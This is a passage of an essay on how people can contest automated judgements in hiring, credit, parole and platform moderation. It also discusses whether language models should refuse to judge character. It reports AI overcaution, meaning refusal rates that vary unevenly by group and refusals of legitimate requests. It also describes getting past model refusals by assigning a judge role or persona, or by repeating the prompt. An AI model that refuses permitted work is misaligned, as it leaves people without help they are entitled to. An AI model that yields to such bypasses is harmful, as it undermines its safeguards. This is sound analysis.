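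An earlier ruling gives Eightfold some support. The law firm Mintz (2015) described a case against LinkedIn over a feature that helped employers find people who had worked with an applicant. The judge held that the results were not consumer reports, partly because users had given LinkedIn the information in order to share it. But a list of former colleagues is much less evaluative than a prediction of how successful an applicant will be.

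In *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit*, Polenberg (2026), a business trial lawyer, develops the defence by arguing that courts should ask who gathered and analysed the information, who delivered a report to someone else, and who controlled the system. A company that sells database software doesn't become a reporting agency just because its customers store personal data in it.

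Polenberg also argues that an AI model doesn't furnish reports because it only responds when someone activates it. This is less convincing, because a credit bureau also usually sends a report in response to a lender's request, and the lender chooses the applicant and decides what to do with the result.

The best test is probably where the data comes from. If an employer supplies the applications and Eightfold's software only sorts them, the employer is doing its own screening with a tool it bought. If Eightfold adds outside information, or uses what it learned from one employer's applicants to score another's, it looks more like a bureau. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took a similar view in guidance from 2024. The Trump administration rescinded that guidance in 2025, but Epstein Becker Green point out that this didn't change the statute.

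ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) says it is unclear whether the plaintiffs' theory will succeed, but notes that using an algorithm doesn't by itself exempt a report from the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Courts have long applied the Act to reports containing opinions and information about reputation.

Eightfold moved the case to a federal court, where Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on its motion to dismiss on 4 August 2026. As of September she had not ruled, according to Epstein Becker Green. A ruling for the plaintiffs at this stage would only let the case continue.

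The federal Act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, so a class of a million applicants with one violation each could claim between $100 million and $1 billion. California's equivalent guarantees at least $10,000 to someone who sues alone, but that minimum doesn't apply in a class action like this one.

Plaintiffs in federal court must also show concrete harm. Orrick's *Judge dismisses FCRA credit reporting dispute, rejects 'futility exception'* (2026) describes a New York plaintiff who lost because the alleged errors in her credit file had never reached a third party. Kistler and Bhaumik have a stronger case on this point because they allege that employers received their scores. State courts may be more open to such claims. Proskauer's *Askins v. CRST Expedited, Inc* (2026) reports that a California appeal court revived a class action over a trucking company's background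 checks. The trial judge had cut back the case because an earlier ruling required concrete injury.

If the plaintiffs win, applicants could see their files and correct a wrong job title. It is much less certain that they could make Eightfold change a score from 2.5 to 4.

### Loomis and the secret formula

Eric Loomis's case shows how little someone can do to contest a score when the data are accurate but the formula is secret. Police in Wisconsin arrested him in 2013 over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including trying to flee an officer. COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that using the rating was unfair because the company behind COMPAS wouldn't disclose how it weighted the inputs.

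In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court rejected Eric Loomis's challenge to the use of a COMPAS risk score in his sentencing. It reasoned that he could check the public records and his own answers, which the software used to calculate the score, and that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. But it held that judges may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required reports containing COMPAS scores to include warnings for judges that the scoring method is secret and that studies have questioned how the tool treats minority defendants.

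The court therefore protected Loomis's ability to correct facts but not to dispute the inference drawn from them. He could check that his age was right but could not learn how much it had counted against him. The warnings may not help much either, because a judge who heeds them still has no guidance on how far to discount the score.

COMPAS also seems to offer little to justify its secrecy. Dressel and Farid's formula, which uses only age and number of past convictions, was about as accurate as COMPAS on the Florida data. A court could publish such a formula, and a defendant could then contest each number in it.

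### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement, SB 26-189, in May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the requirements for risk-management programmes and annual impact assessments and focuses on the rights of the people judged.

Colorado's law applies when automated technology materially influences an important decision about matters such as jobs, lending or housing. According to Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, an organisation that makes an unfavourable decision must send the person a plain description of the decision and the technology's role, a simple way to ask for more information, and an explanation of the right to correct data and ask for human review. The bill's sponsors say in Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation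 to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* that organisations have 30 days to provide this explanation.

The right to correction covers only factually incorrect data, so Denise couldn't use it to change her 58. The right to meaningful human review could help her more, because a reviewer can reject the inference even when every fact is right. In principle, the law therefore covers all six steps.

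Enforcement is weaker. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the attorney general enforces the law. Until 2030, the attorney general must give an organisation 60 days' notice before suing, and a chance to fix the violation where possible. An employer could therefore ignore requests until it received that notice, then start answering them. That would help later applicants, but it would come too late for Denise to get the job.

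Language models may also make it unclear which tools the law covers. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* excludes a tool used solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review. A recruiter might ask a language model to summarise Denise's interview and get back "candidate was evasive about her last job", which is a judgement of her character presented as a summary. If employers could classify such judgements as summaries, applicants would lose their rights under the bill in some of the cases where the grounds for a judgement are hardest to see.

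Other states concentrate on notice. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions, but it has withdrawn its draft rules on what the notice must contain. From October 2027, Connecticut will require many employers to name the AI product and describe the data it analyses.

### Europe: from solely automated decisions to explanations

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not cover decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

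The word "solely" leaves an obvious loophole, because an employer can have a manager glance at each rejection and then argue that a person made the decision. The SCHUFA case of December 2023 partly closed a second loophole, dividing the work between two companies.

After a lender refused her credit, a woman asked SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, what it held about her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general account of its method, but kept the weights secret and said that lenders made the actual decisions. The EU's top court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, she could be left without protection, because the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated and the bureau would owe no explanation for a decision it hadn't made.

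Eightfold's defence in California resembles SCHUFA's, though the laws differ. Each company produces a score and says that its customer makes the decision, but the customer may be unable to say where the score came from.

In February 2025, the court decided a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, in which a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check found her a bad risk. The court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Sending her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how a change in her data would have changed the result might be.

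An explanation of that last kind is useful when people can act on it. Rafiq can work out when to apply again if he is told, "You would have passed with two years at the same address." If Denise is told, "You would have passed if you had looked more confident," she mostly learns how to perform in the next interview, and the explanation doesn't show that confidence is evidence of honesty.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, including many used for hiring and credit scoring. The decision must significantly affect someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 applies even if a person made the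 final decision. However, it doesn't give the affected person a right to have the decision reviewed or changed.

EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the main duties for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A lawyer could argue that Article 86 already applies because it is in a different chapter from the postponed duties. An opponent could reply that Article 86 depends on a definition of high-risk systems in the postponed chapter. An applicant who needs an explanation before 2 December 2027 would be wiser to rely on the GDPR.

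### Appeals on platforms

If Hollis lived in the EU, the Digital Services Act would give her a clearer way to contest a decision than most job applicants have. A platform that suspends an account or withholds payments for breaking its rules must send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts the platform relied on, the rule it applied, whether it used automated means, and how to appeal.

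She would then have at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise complaint handling, and software alone may not decide complaints. She could also go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. This costs users little or nothing, while the platform normally pays a fee. The body's decision doesn't bind the platform, and a case can take 90 days or more, so she might win and still not get her money in time. Small platforms are exempt from the duties on complaints and outside disputes.

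Users challenge moderation decisions far more often through platforms' own complaint systems than through outside bodies. The European Commission reported in early 2026 that users had challenged about 165 million decisions through the platforms' systems since 2024, and that platforms had reversed nearly 50 million of them, or about 30%. In the first half of 2025, outside bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

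These figures cover only the decisions that people chose to appeal, so they don't show that platforms get 30% or 52% of all their decisions wrong. Suppose a marketplace suspends 1,000 sellers and 100 of them are honest, an error rate of 10%. If 60 of the honest sellers and 90 of the fraudsters appeal, and the reviewers make no mistakes, they will reverse 60 of 150 decisions, or 40%. If a confusing form deters all but five of the honest sellers while the same 90 fraudsters appeal, the reversal rate will fall to about 5%, though the error rate is still 10%.

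Reviewers also make mistakes, and some reversals aren't based on the merits of the case. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the outside bodies, can rule for a user by default when the platform doesn't send it the disputed content. A low reversal rate could mean that reviewers defer to the software.

Estimating the error rate requires checking decisions that nobody appealed. The US Federal Trade Commission did something similar in a study published in 2013, in which 1,001 people reviewed their credit reports with expert help, whether or not they had suspected a problem. About a quarter found an error that might affect their credit score, and after disputes, about 5% of participants moved into a better risk category. A platform could have its best reviewers recheck a few hundred randomly chosen suspensions each month.

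### Gaming, secrecy and cost

The most common objection to giving reasons is that people will use them to cheat. This is a serious concern in fraud detection. If a marketplace announced that it flags anyone who lists more than ten cameras within a week of moving, fraudsters would list ten or fewer.

But a platform can tell Hollis which facts counted against her without publishing its thresholds. She can then send the tenancy agreement. A fraudster can also learn from such a notice, so the platform may have to leave out the signals that are easiest to evade and show them to an outside reviewer instead.

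In lending and hiring, the objection is weaker because its strength depends on the signal. If lenders disclose that they count rent payments, people may pay their rent more reliably, which is what lenders want. If an employer discloses that its software penalises hedging, applicants will stop hedging without becoming more honest. Signals like hedging, which lose their value once people know about them, are a poor basis for rejecting applicants.

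Companies also object that disclosure would expose trade secrets. They have a legitimate interest in stopping competitors from copying their models, but they can usually give a person the reasons for a decision without revealing the formula. FICO, for example, publishes the rough weight of each category in its credit score and keeps the details secret. When someone needs the details, a judge can examine them privately. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the court required companies that claim secrecy to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs both sides' interests. Lawyers' confidentiality may be a harder obstacle. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a magistrate judge held in May 2026 that some bias tests prepared at lawyers' direction could stay secret but the underlying performance data could not.

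The staff time needed for appeals depends heavily on scale. Suppose an employer rejects 10,000 applicants, 5% of them ask for a review and each review takes 20 minutes. That is about 167 hours of work, which a company that size can probably manage. For platforms, reviewing 165 million complaints at two minutes each would take 5.5 million hours. Platforms therefore have a good reason to let software sort the complaints, as long as a person handles those where the user has sent new evidence or could lose a livelihood.

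Applying the Fair Credit Reporting Act to hiring scores would cost more than a process limited to applicants who complain, because the Act requires paperwork for every applicant. ZwillGen notes that existing state AI laws on hiring require far less. A cheaper rule could require a short notice to every applicant and fuller reasons on request.

### Whether people use their rights

The limited evidence from hiring is discouraging. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to notify applicants and publish a bias audit. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from 18 and notices from 13. Employers have wide discretion to decide that the law doesn't cover their tools, so a missing notice doesn't prove a violation. A state audit in December 2025 found that the city's enforcement agency had received only two complaints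 about such tools in two years, though few people can complain about a tool they haven't been told about.

People also often fail to appeal even when they know about a decision and have a good chance of winning. In 2023, insurers in Medicare Advantage, a system of private health plans for older and disabled Americans, refused about 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. According to the health-policy organisation KFF, patients and doctors appealed about 12% of these refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed more than 80% of those appealed. The refusals nobody appealed may have been justified more often, but probably not all of them were correct.

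Design probably explains much of the difference between two complaints in New York and 165 million in Europe. A suspended user knows what happened, can often appeal from the same screen, and wants a particular account back. Denise doesn't know that software scored her, and even if she did, she could apply for several other jobs in the time it would take to argue about one. She would benefit more if the employer had to show that its honesty score worked before using it on anyone.

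## Whether AI models should refuse to judge character

A developer could protect Denise more directly by training its model not to score anyone's honesty. Her employer would then have to choose a cashier some other way. Whether that would be an improvement depends partly on what the model does instead of giving a score.

### One request, five responses

A manager is hiring an office administrator and gives a language model this instruction: "Rate this applicant's honesty from 1 to 10 from the attached emails." There are nine emails. In one, the applicant writes that he left his last job in March, and in another he mentions a project he finished there in May. In a third, he points out that the firm has refunded him £18 too much for his train fare. The model could respond in five ways:

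- Refusal: it replies that it doesn't rate people's honesty.
- Abstention: it replies that nine emails aren't enough evidence for a rating.
- Evidence without a verdict: it points out the conflicting dates and the £18, and leaves the manager to interpret them.
- A narrower question about conduct: it answers whether the applicant gave inconsistent dates. He did, and his former employer could confirm the right one.
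- A verdict with stated uncertainty: it answers "6, but anything from 3 to 9 would fit these emails".

A model can withhold a character rating by refusing or by abstaining. A model that refuses would still withhold the rating if it had 900 emails to read, whereas one that abstains might give a rating if someone supplied better evidence. Abstaining can also make an applicant look suspect. If the model rates four applicants and then replies that it can't judge the fifth, the manager may wonder what is wrong with the fifth applicant.

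The uncertainty in the verdict with a range has no clear meaning, even though the range makes the verdict look careful. Nobody has defined what people who score 6 for honesty do, so nobody can check the score the way they can check a forecaster's 70% chances of rain against the weather. The manager may also remember the 6 and forget the range.

The best reply to this request probably combines three of the responses. The model would explain that the emails can't support a rating, report both facts, and suggest asking the applicant about the dates. It would have to include the £18, since reporting only the conflicting dates would amount to an unfavourable verdict.

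### What EU law bans

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans some uses of AI outright and has applied since 2 February 2025. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements* summarises the bans for the company's customers. Three of them concern judgements of people:

- Social scoring: scoring people over a period of time by their behaviour or their known, inferred or predicted characteristics. The ban applies if the score leads to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated social context, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to their behaviour.
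- Crime prediction: assessing the risk that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on their personality traits.
- Emotion recognition: inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.

These bans do not cover most of the systems that employers, lenders and platforms use. Under guidelines the European Commission published in February 2025, for example, lenders may score creditworthiness from income, spending and other relevant financial facts, and companies may check transactions for fraud. A marketplace could therefore score Hollis's camera sales, but passing the score to landlords would come much closer to social scoring.

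The Act bans crime prediction tools only if they rely solely on profiling. It classes tools that estimate the risk of reoffending as high-risk if they rely on more than that. A European prison service could probably use a score that counts convictions if an official also weighed the facts of each case. A law like Louisiana's, which lets a score alone rule out parole, would be harder to defend.

The guidelines apply the ban on emotion recognition to job applicants as well as employees, but only when the software uses biometric data, such as a face or a voice. The ban would cover software that inferred nervousness from Denise's voice, but not software that judged her by her words.

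Rating the applicant's honesty probably falls outside all three bans, because the rating is based on text, does not predict crime and affects only the job he applied for. The applicant could argue that rejecting him over a groundless score is unjustified treatment, but he would also have to show that a score based on nine emails counts as scoring over a period of time. The Act's postponed duties for high-risk hiring systems would cover a tool built for this purpose.

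### What the companies' rules allow

AI companies also set limits in their terms of use. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) barred businesses from using Claude, the company's language model, to score people on their trustworthiness or social behaviour, or to decide on parole or sentencing. It also barred automated decisions about jobs, housing and credit. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) kept the bans on scoring people and on parole and sentencing decisions, but allowed hiring and credit uses if a qualified professional reviewed each decision and the business disclosed that it used AI.

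The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy* from the policy tracker ConductAtlas. It loosens the original ban on trustworthiness scores, which now applies only when the user scores people "without notification or their consent". It also tightens the criminal justice ban to cover suggesting decisions as well as making them, including decisions to grant or revoke early release.

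OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, bar evaluating or classifying individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits, as the October 2025 version did. They also require human review of high-stakes actions in areas such as employment and credit. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bars automated decisions in such areas if they seriously harm someone's rights and no human supervises them, but it has no clause on character or social scoring.

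| Policy | Judging trustworthiness or traits | Parole and crime | Hiring and credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Scores barred | Parole and sentencing decisions barred | Automated decisions barred |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Scores barred | Parole and sentencing decisions barred | Allowed with qualified review and disclosure |
| Anthropic, late 2026 | Scores barred without notice or consent | Making or suggesting decisions barred | Allowed with qualified review and disclosure |
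| OpenAI, late 2026 | Classifying people by personal traits barred | Prediction based solely on traits or profiling barred; law enforcement uses need approval | Human review required |
| Google, 2024 | No specific rule | Human supervision required | Human supervision required |

Anthropic's condition of notice or consent may be easy to meet. The phrase could mean that notice alone is enough, in which case a line in an application form might satisfy it. Even real consent means little if applicants who refuse can't get the job.

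Anthropic requires review by a qualified person, which it defines as someone with the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field. An experienced recruiter can evaluate a claim about someone's bookkeeping skills, but it is much less clear that anyone is qualified to check an honesty score of 6. If nobody is, an employer can't meet the requirement. However, the requirement doesn't cover internal summaries and analysis that aren't the final recommendation, so a recruiter might treat "seems evasive" as part of a summary that needs no review. Colorado's law has the same weakness.

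OpenAI's clause is broader than the EU ban it resembles, because it applies even without scoring over a period of time or unfavourable treatment. Read literally, it would stop a parent from asking an OpenAI model whether a babysitter seems patient. OpenAI probably doesn't intend that, since it also allows employment decisions with human review, but it doesn't explain in the policy how evaluating an applicant differs from evaluating their personal traits. The clause applies more clearly to political campaigning, where OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* cite it alongside a ban on assessing which voter should get which campaign message.

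An earlier version of Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* prohibited automated decisions in areas such as employment and finance, without mentioning supervision. But Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* says the update introduced no new policies, so the company had presumably already allowed supervised decisions.

The three companies therefore treat the manager's request differently. Anthropic allows it if the applicant is notified and a qualified person reviews the result. OpenAI seems to bar it, and Google allows it under human supervision. Anthropic can also make exceptions in contracts with some government customers, and OpenAI can make them for partners it approves.

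### Rules for users and behaviour of models

What a usage policy allows customers to do can differ from what a model will do when asked. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates the company's usage policies from its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI acknowledges there that its models don't yet fully match the Spec.

A model may answer a request that breaks its developer's usage policy because it can't verify whether the applicant agreed to a rating or whether a qualified person will check it. It may also decline a permitted request. Under Anthropic's policy, triggering an automatic block doesn't by itself mean that a user has broken the rules. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes enforcement against users as uneven across digital technologies generally.

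Several rules in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) are relevant to the honesty request. The model should assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous, and shouldn't supply private or sensitive information about people. If a user has a legitimate goal but asks for forbidden help, the model should decline and suggest another way to achieve the goal. For example, a user who asks how to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim should get help with the claim instead. By the same reasoning, a manager who wants a trustworthy administrator should get help checking the dates.

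OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August update that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about limits. The assumption that nine emails can reveal a person's honesty looks like an unsupported premise. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic similarly asks the model to be accurate about its uncertainty and treats needless refusals as having downsides.

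Models follow such documents imperfectly. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models, and even the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 84% adherence to Anthropic's constitution. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's rules. Both models are now old.

### How often models decline

Most research on refusals concerns plainly harmful requests, but one recent study is closely related to judging trust. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) asked models to assess a person who reports something. When the person was given no description, two models declined in 23% to 57% of cases. Adding a trait, even being tall or left-handed, made them decline more often.

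Many of the answers were exactly 0.5, while at most 1.4% in any version of the test fell between 0.5 and 0.6. Real estimates would be unlikely to leave such a gap, so 0.5 was probably often a way of declining to answer. In hiring, if a model writes "5 out of 10" because it can't tell, an employer with a cutoff of 6 will reject the applicant as if the model had found something against them.

Declining to judge someone's character can also be unfair to that person. The models in the study didn't appear biased against protected groups, and when they gave an estimate, it tended to be slightly generous. But according to the study, this apparent lack of bias doesn't account for the information lost when they decline. For example, an honest witness whom a model won't assess gets no credit for being honest.

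Refusal rates vary widely between models and depend on who the request is about. *VISTA* (2026) tested six models with questions about people in pictures. Four refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group. Qwen2-VL refused 35% of the time for Black people and 51% for Asian people, and Phi-3.5-Vision refused more often overall.

*Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, while Gemma 3 and Mistral refused none. It also points out that standard bias tests would miss this difference because they discard refusals before measuring anything.

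The wording of a prompt and the role it gives a model can also change whether the model refuses. GPT-4o usually refused to predict from a description and photograph whether someone would reoffend, until Mallari and colleagues told it that it was a judge. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) found that assigning a persona significantly changed refusal rates in almost all the models it tested. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested personas based on traits such as race and religion, and found that they had less effect in more capable models.

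Asking again may also get past a refusal. In *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025), all four models refused less often as researchers repeated the same prompt. Even if its refusal rate stayed the same, a model that refused at random half the time would answer at least one of four attempts 94% of the time. Refusals this easy to get past mostly inconvenience people who accept the first answer.

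Older tests suggest that models seldom treated gatekeeping decisions as a risk. In *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), automated decision-making was one of the three areas where models refused least often. The Claude 3 models refused only about 71% of requests across 11 categories that the EU AI Act bans or treats as high-risk. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) criticises AIR-Bench for reporting refusal rates without confidence intervals.

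Using such a benchmark for character judgements could also penalise a model for reporting facts without giving a rating. AIR-Bench gives a response 1 for refusing, 0.5 for an ambiguous answer and 0 for harmful compliance, and its main measure counts only the 1s. A model that reported the conflicting dates and the £18 without a rating might well get 0.5, which would rank it below a model that simply declined to help.

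Over-refusal means refusing valid and safe requests. *aiXamine* (2025) tests for it with harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as "how to kill a Python process". Questions about someone's character are harder to classify because the same request may come from a worried parent or a stalker.

How a model refuses matters too. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, gave 16 models 200 harmful prompts. The models declined in 77% of cases overall, but only 47% when the request was for specialised advice. Of the refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, only 1% cited an inability to do the task, and 39% offered a safer alternative. An ethical reason makes sense for refusing a request to build a bomb, but it would be a poor answer to the manager, because the main problem with his request is that the emails don't contain the answer. He may learn more from hearing that than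 from a lecture on fairness.

Models can also learn to abstain. When Castleman and colleagues gave models pairs of equally qualified software engineers, Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained 99% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 18%. They point out that many real screening systems force a choice, so employers may have to allow abstention before they can benefit from it.

### The argument for refusal

The case for refusing has five premises:

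1. A language model's verdict on character is a weak guide to what the person will do.
2. A wrong verdict can cost someone a job, a loan or years of freedom.
3. The person usually can't contest it.
4. People give a fluent verdict more weight than it deserves.
5. The same model advises a huge number of people, so its mistakes recur.

The first premise is well supported for honesty inferred from conversation or writing. It is weaker for narrow traits with a long record, such as paying rent on time. It could also become false if a vendor followed applicants after hiring and found that its scores predicted theft.

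Supporters of abstention and supporters of refusal disagree about whether a model should judge character once it has better evidence. If poor evidence is the only problem, the model should abstain now and answer when the evidence improves. Someone who shares Basu's view that we wrong people by predicting them the way we predict objects would want the model to refuse even with better evidence.

The second and third premises vary most between settings. A parole recommendation can keep someone in prison, whereas a bad guess about a flatmate's tidiness may cause a few weeks of annoyance. Suspended sellers in the EU have a right to appeal, but rejected applicants often don't know that software scored them. In private life, there is usually no formal decision to appeal, though people can talk to each other.

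Support for the fourth premise is indirect. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment followed a biased AI even when they rated its recommendations as poor, so adding "this is only an estimate" may not help much. But the applicants in that experiment were equally qualified, and a mother who has known a babysitter for years would have much more reason to trust her own view.

The fifth premise holds for large employers and widely used models. A private question about one person doesn't cause the same repeated rejections, but a model with a systematic prejudice will still pass that prejudice on to millions of users.

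These premises make a strong case against giving verdicts on character in hiring, parole and lending. They don't show that a model should refuse all help, because they are much weaker reasons against reporting evidence or answering a narrower question. The argument also relies on an unstated sixth premise, that people are better off with whatever happens after the model declines. Most of the objections are to that premise.

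### Objections and replies

One objection to refusal is that human judges may be worse. Parole boards are inconsistent, interviewers like people who resemble them, and when a model refuses, the decision goes back to these people. This is a good argument for making predictions with formulas tested against outcomes, but a much weaker one for asking a language model about someone's honesty, since the models that Mallari and colleagues tested predicted reoffending no better than lay people did. An employer that distrusts its interviewers would do better to ask every applicant the same job-related questions.

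Users may also turn to less careful tools. Refusal rates in *VISTA* differ so much that a manager refused by one model can soon find another that will answer. Suppose a careful model would wrongly judge 20% of honest applicants to be dishonest, managers alone 15%, and a careless tool 30%. If the careful model refuses, honest applicants benefit only if fewer than a third of managers switch to the careless tool. Nobody knows the real figures, but managers are probably less likely to switch if the model gives them something useful, which is a good reason for it to offer the evidence but not to invent a number.

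Refusal can also block legitimate help. Someone may need to know whether a message is a scam, whether a landlord's threats are legal, or whether to report a colleague who keeps altering receipts. These questions all involve judging another person to some extent, and a model that declined every request mentioning trust or honesty would leave people without help when they need advice. This is a sound objection to broad refusal, but a model can help most of these users by assessing the conduct and suggesting what to do next, without judging anyone's character.

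The hardest objection is that conduct can't be clearly separated from character. "He altered a receipt on 3 May" describes conduct and "he is dishonest" describes character, but "he regularly alters receipts" is somewhere between the two. If the record contains 40 altered receipts, refusing to call him dishonest may seem absurd. Even calling one email deceptive requires a judgement about what the writer knew and intended.

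The line is blurred, but a model doesn't need a perfect one if it gives only answers that evidence could disprove. For the man with 40 altered receipts, the model can report the pattern, which is more damning than calling him dishonest.

Asking a model about specific conduct rather than character helps only if the model has enough evidence to answer. "How likely is she to steal from the till this year?" is a question about conduct, and events could in principle prove the answer wrong, but a model with only nine emails to go on has no good basis for a percentage.

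### Four hard cases

Suppose a father is choosing between two babysitters and gives an AI model their messages and references. The stakes are high for his child, and he is free to choose either sitter without giving reasons. Refusing outright would be unhelpful, but a score of 9 out of 10 could do more harm than a low one, because it might reassure him enough to skip calling a previous family. The model should point out anything concrete, such as a message in which one sitter mentions leaving a toddler alone in the bath, and suggest questions for the referees.

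A product for parents in general would be different, because a sitter with a poor rating could lose work with every family that used it. In November 2018 the *Washington Post* reported on Predictim, a start-up that scanned babysitters' social media and gave parents risk ratings for things like drug abuse, bullying and a bad attitude. It asked sitters for consent, but told those who declined that the parent couldn't hire them until they agreed. Anthropic's clause on trust scores might allow such a rating today, since the sitters had agreed to it.

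Suppose a woman asks an AI model whether her partner is lying about where he was on Friday. She is asking about one act rather than his character, but the evidence is still poor. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006) pooled studies of lie detection and found that people correctly distinguished lies from truth only 54% of the time, and there is little reason to expect a model to do much better from a few text messages. The model can point out that he wrote "still at work" at eight and later mentioned leaving at six. It shouldn't conclude that he was lying, since he may have gone back to work, and a mistaken yes could end the relationship or start a dangerous argument.

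The model also can't determine whether she is frightened of a controlling partner or is herself controlling, so it should be careful about encouraging her to search his phone. If the partner is someone she has met only online, who always has a reason to avoid video calls and now wants $4,000 for a medical emergency, the model should tell her plainly that this fits a common scam and that she shouldn't send the money. It shouldn't hedge, because the pattern is well known and waiting would do her little harm.

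When an employer wants to rank 5,000 applicants by integrity, all five premises apply fully and the benefit is small. If the score had a correlation of 0.08 with job performance, roughly the figure for software that infers conscientiousness, and the employer hired the top-scoring tenth, the average recruit would perform better than about 56% of applicants. Random selection would give 50%, without labelling anyone as lacking integrity.

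An employer who asks a model to rank 5,000 applicants by integrity has a real problem, because reading each application for five minutes would take about 417 hours. The model should decline to rank them and offer to check which applicants have the required licence and experience. Anthropic's policy makes this check easier to offer, because its review requirement doesn't cover applying a fixed rule when the model exercises no judgement about the person. If 900 applicants remain, the employer could ask them all the same work-related question or interview a random sample.

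Finally, a prisoner might ask a model for help with a letter to the parole board. He isn't asking the model to judge him, and the model wouldn't be making or suggesting the board's decision by helping him write. If it refused because he mentioned parole, he would have few other sources of help in making his case, while the officials deciding it could have professional help with their own documents.

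The model should ask the prisoner what he did, what has changed and what he plans to do after release, and then help him explain this clearly. It shouldn't invent remorse or a drug course he never took, which would be dishonest and could ruin his case if the board checked. If many prisoners get such help, polished letters will reveal less about the people who sent them, much as rewritten loan requests did in Cong and colleagues' simulation. The board can give less weight to eloquence, which was never good evidence of reform. If a board member pastes the letter into a model and asks whether the prisoner is sincere, the model should reply that it can't tell.
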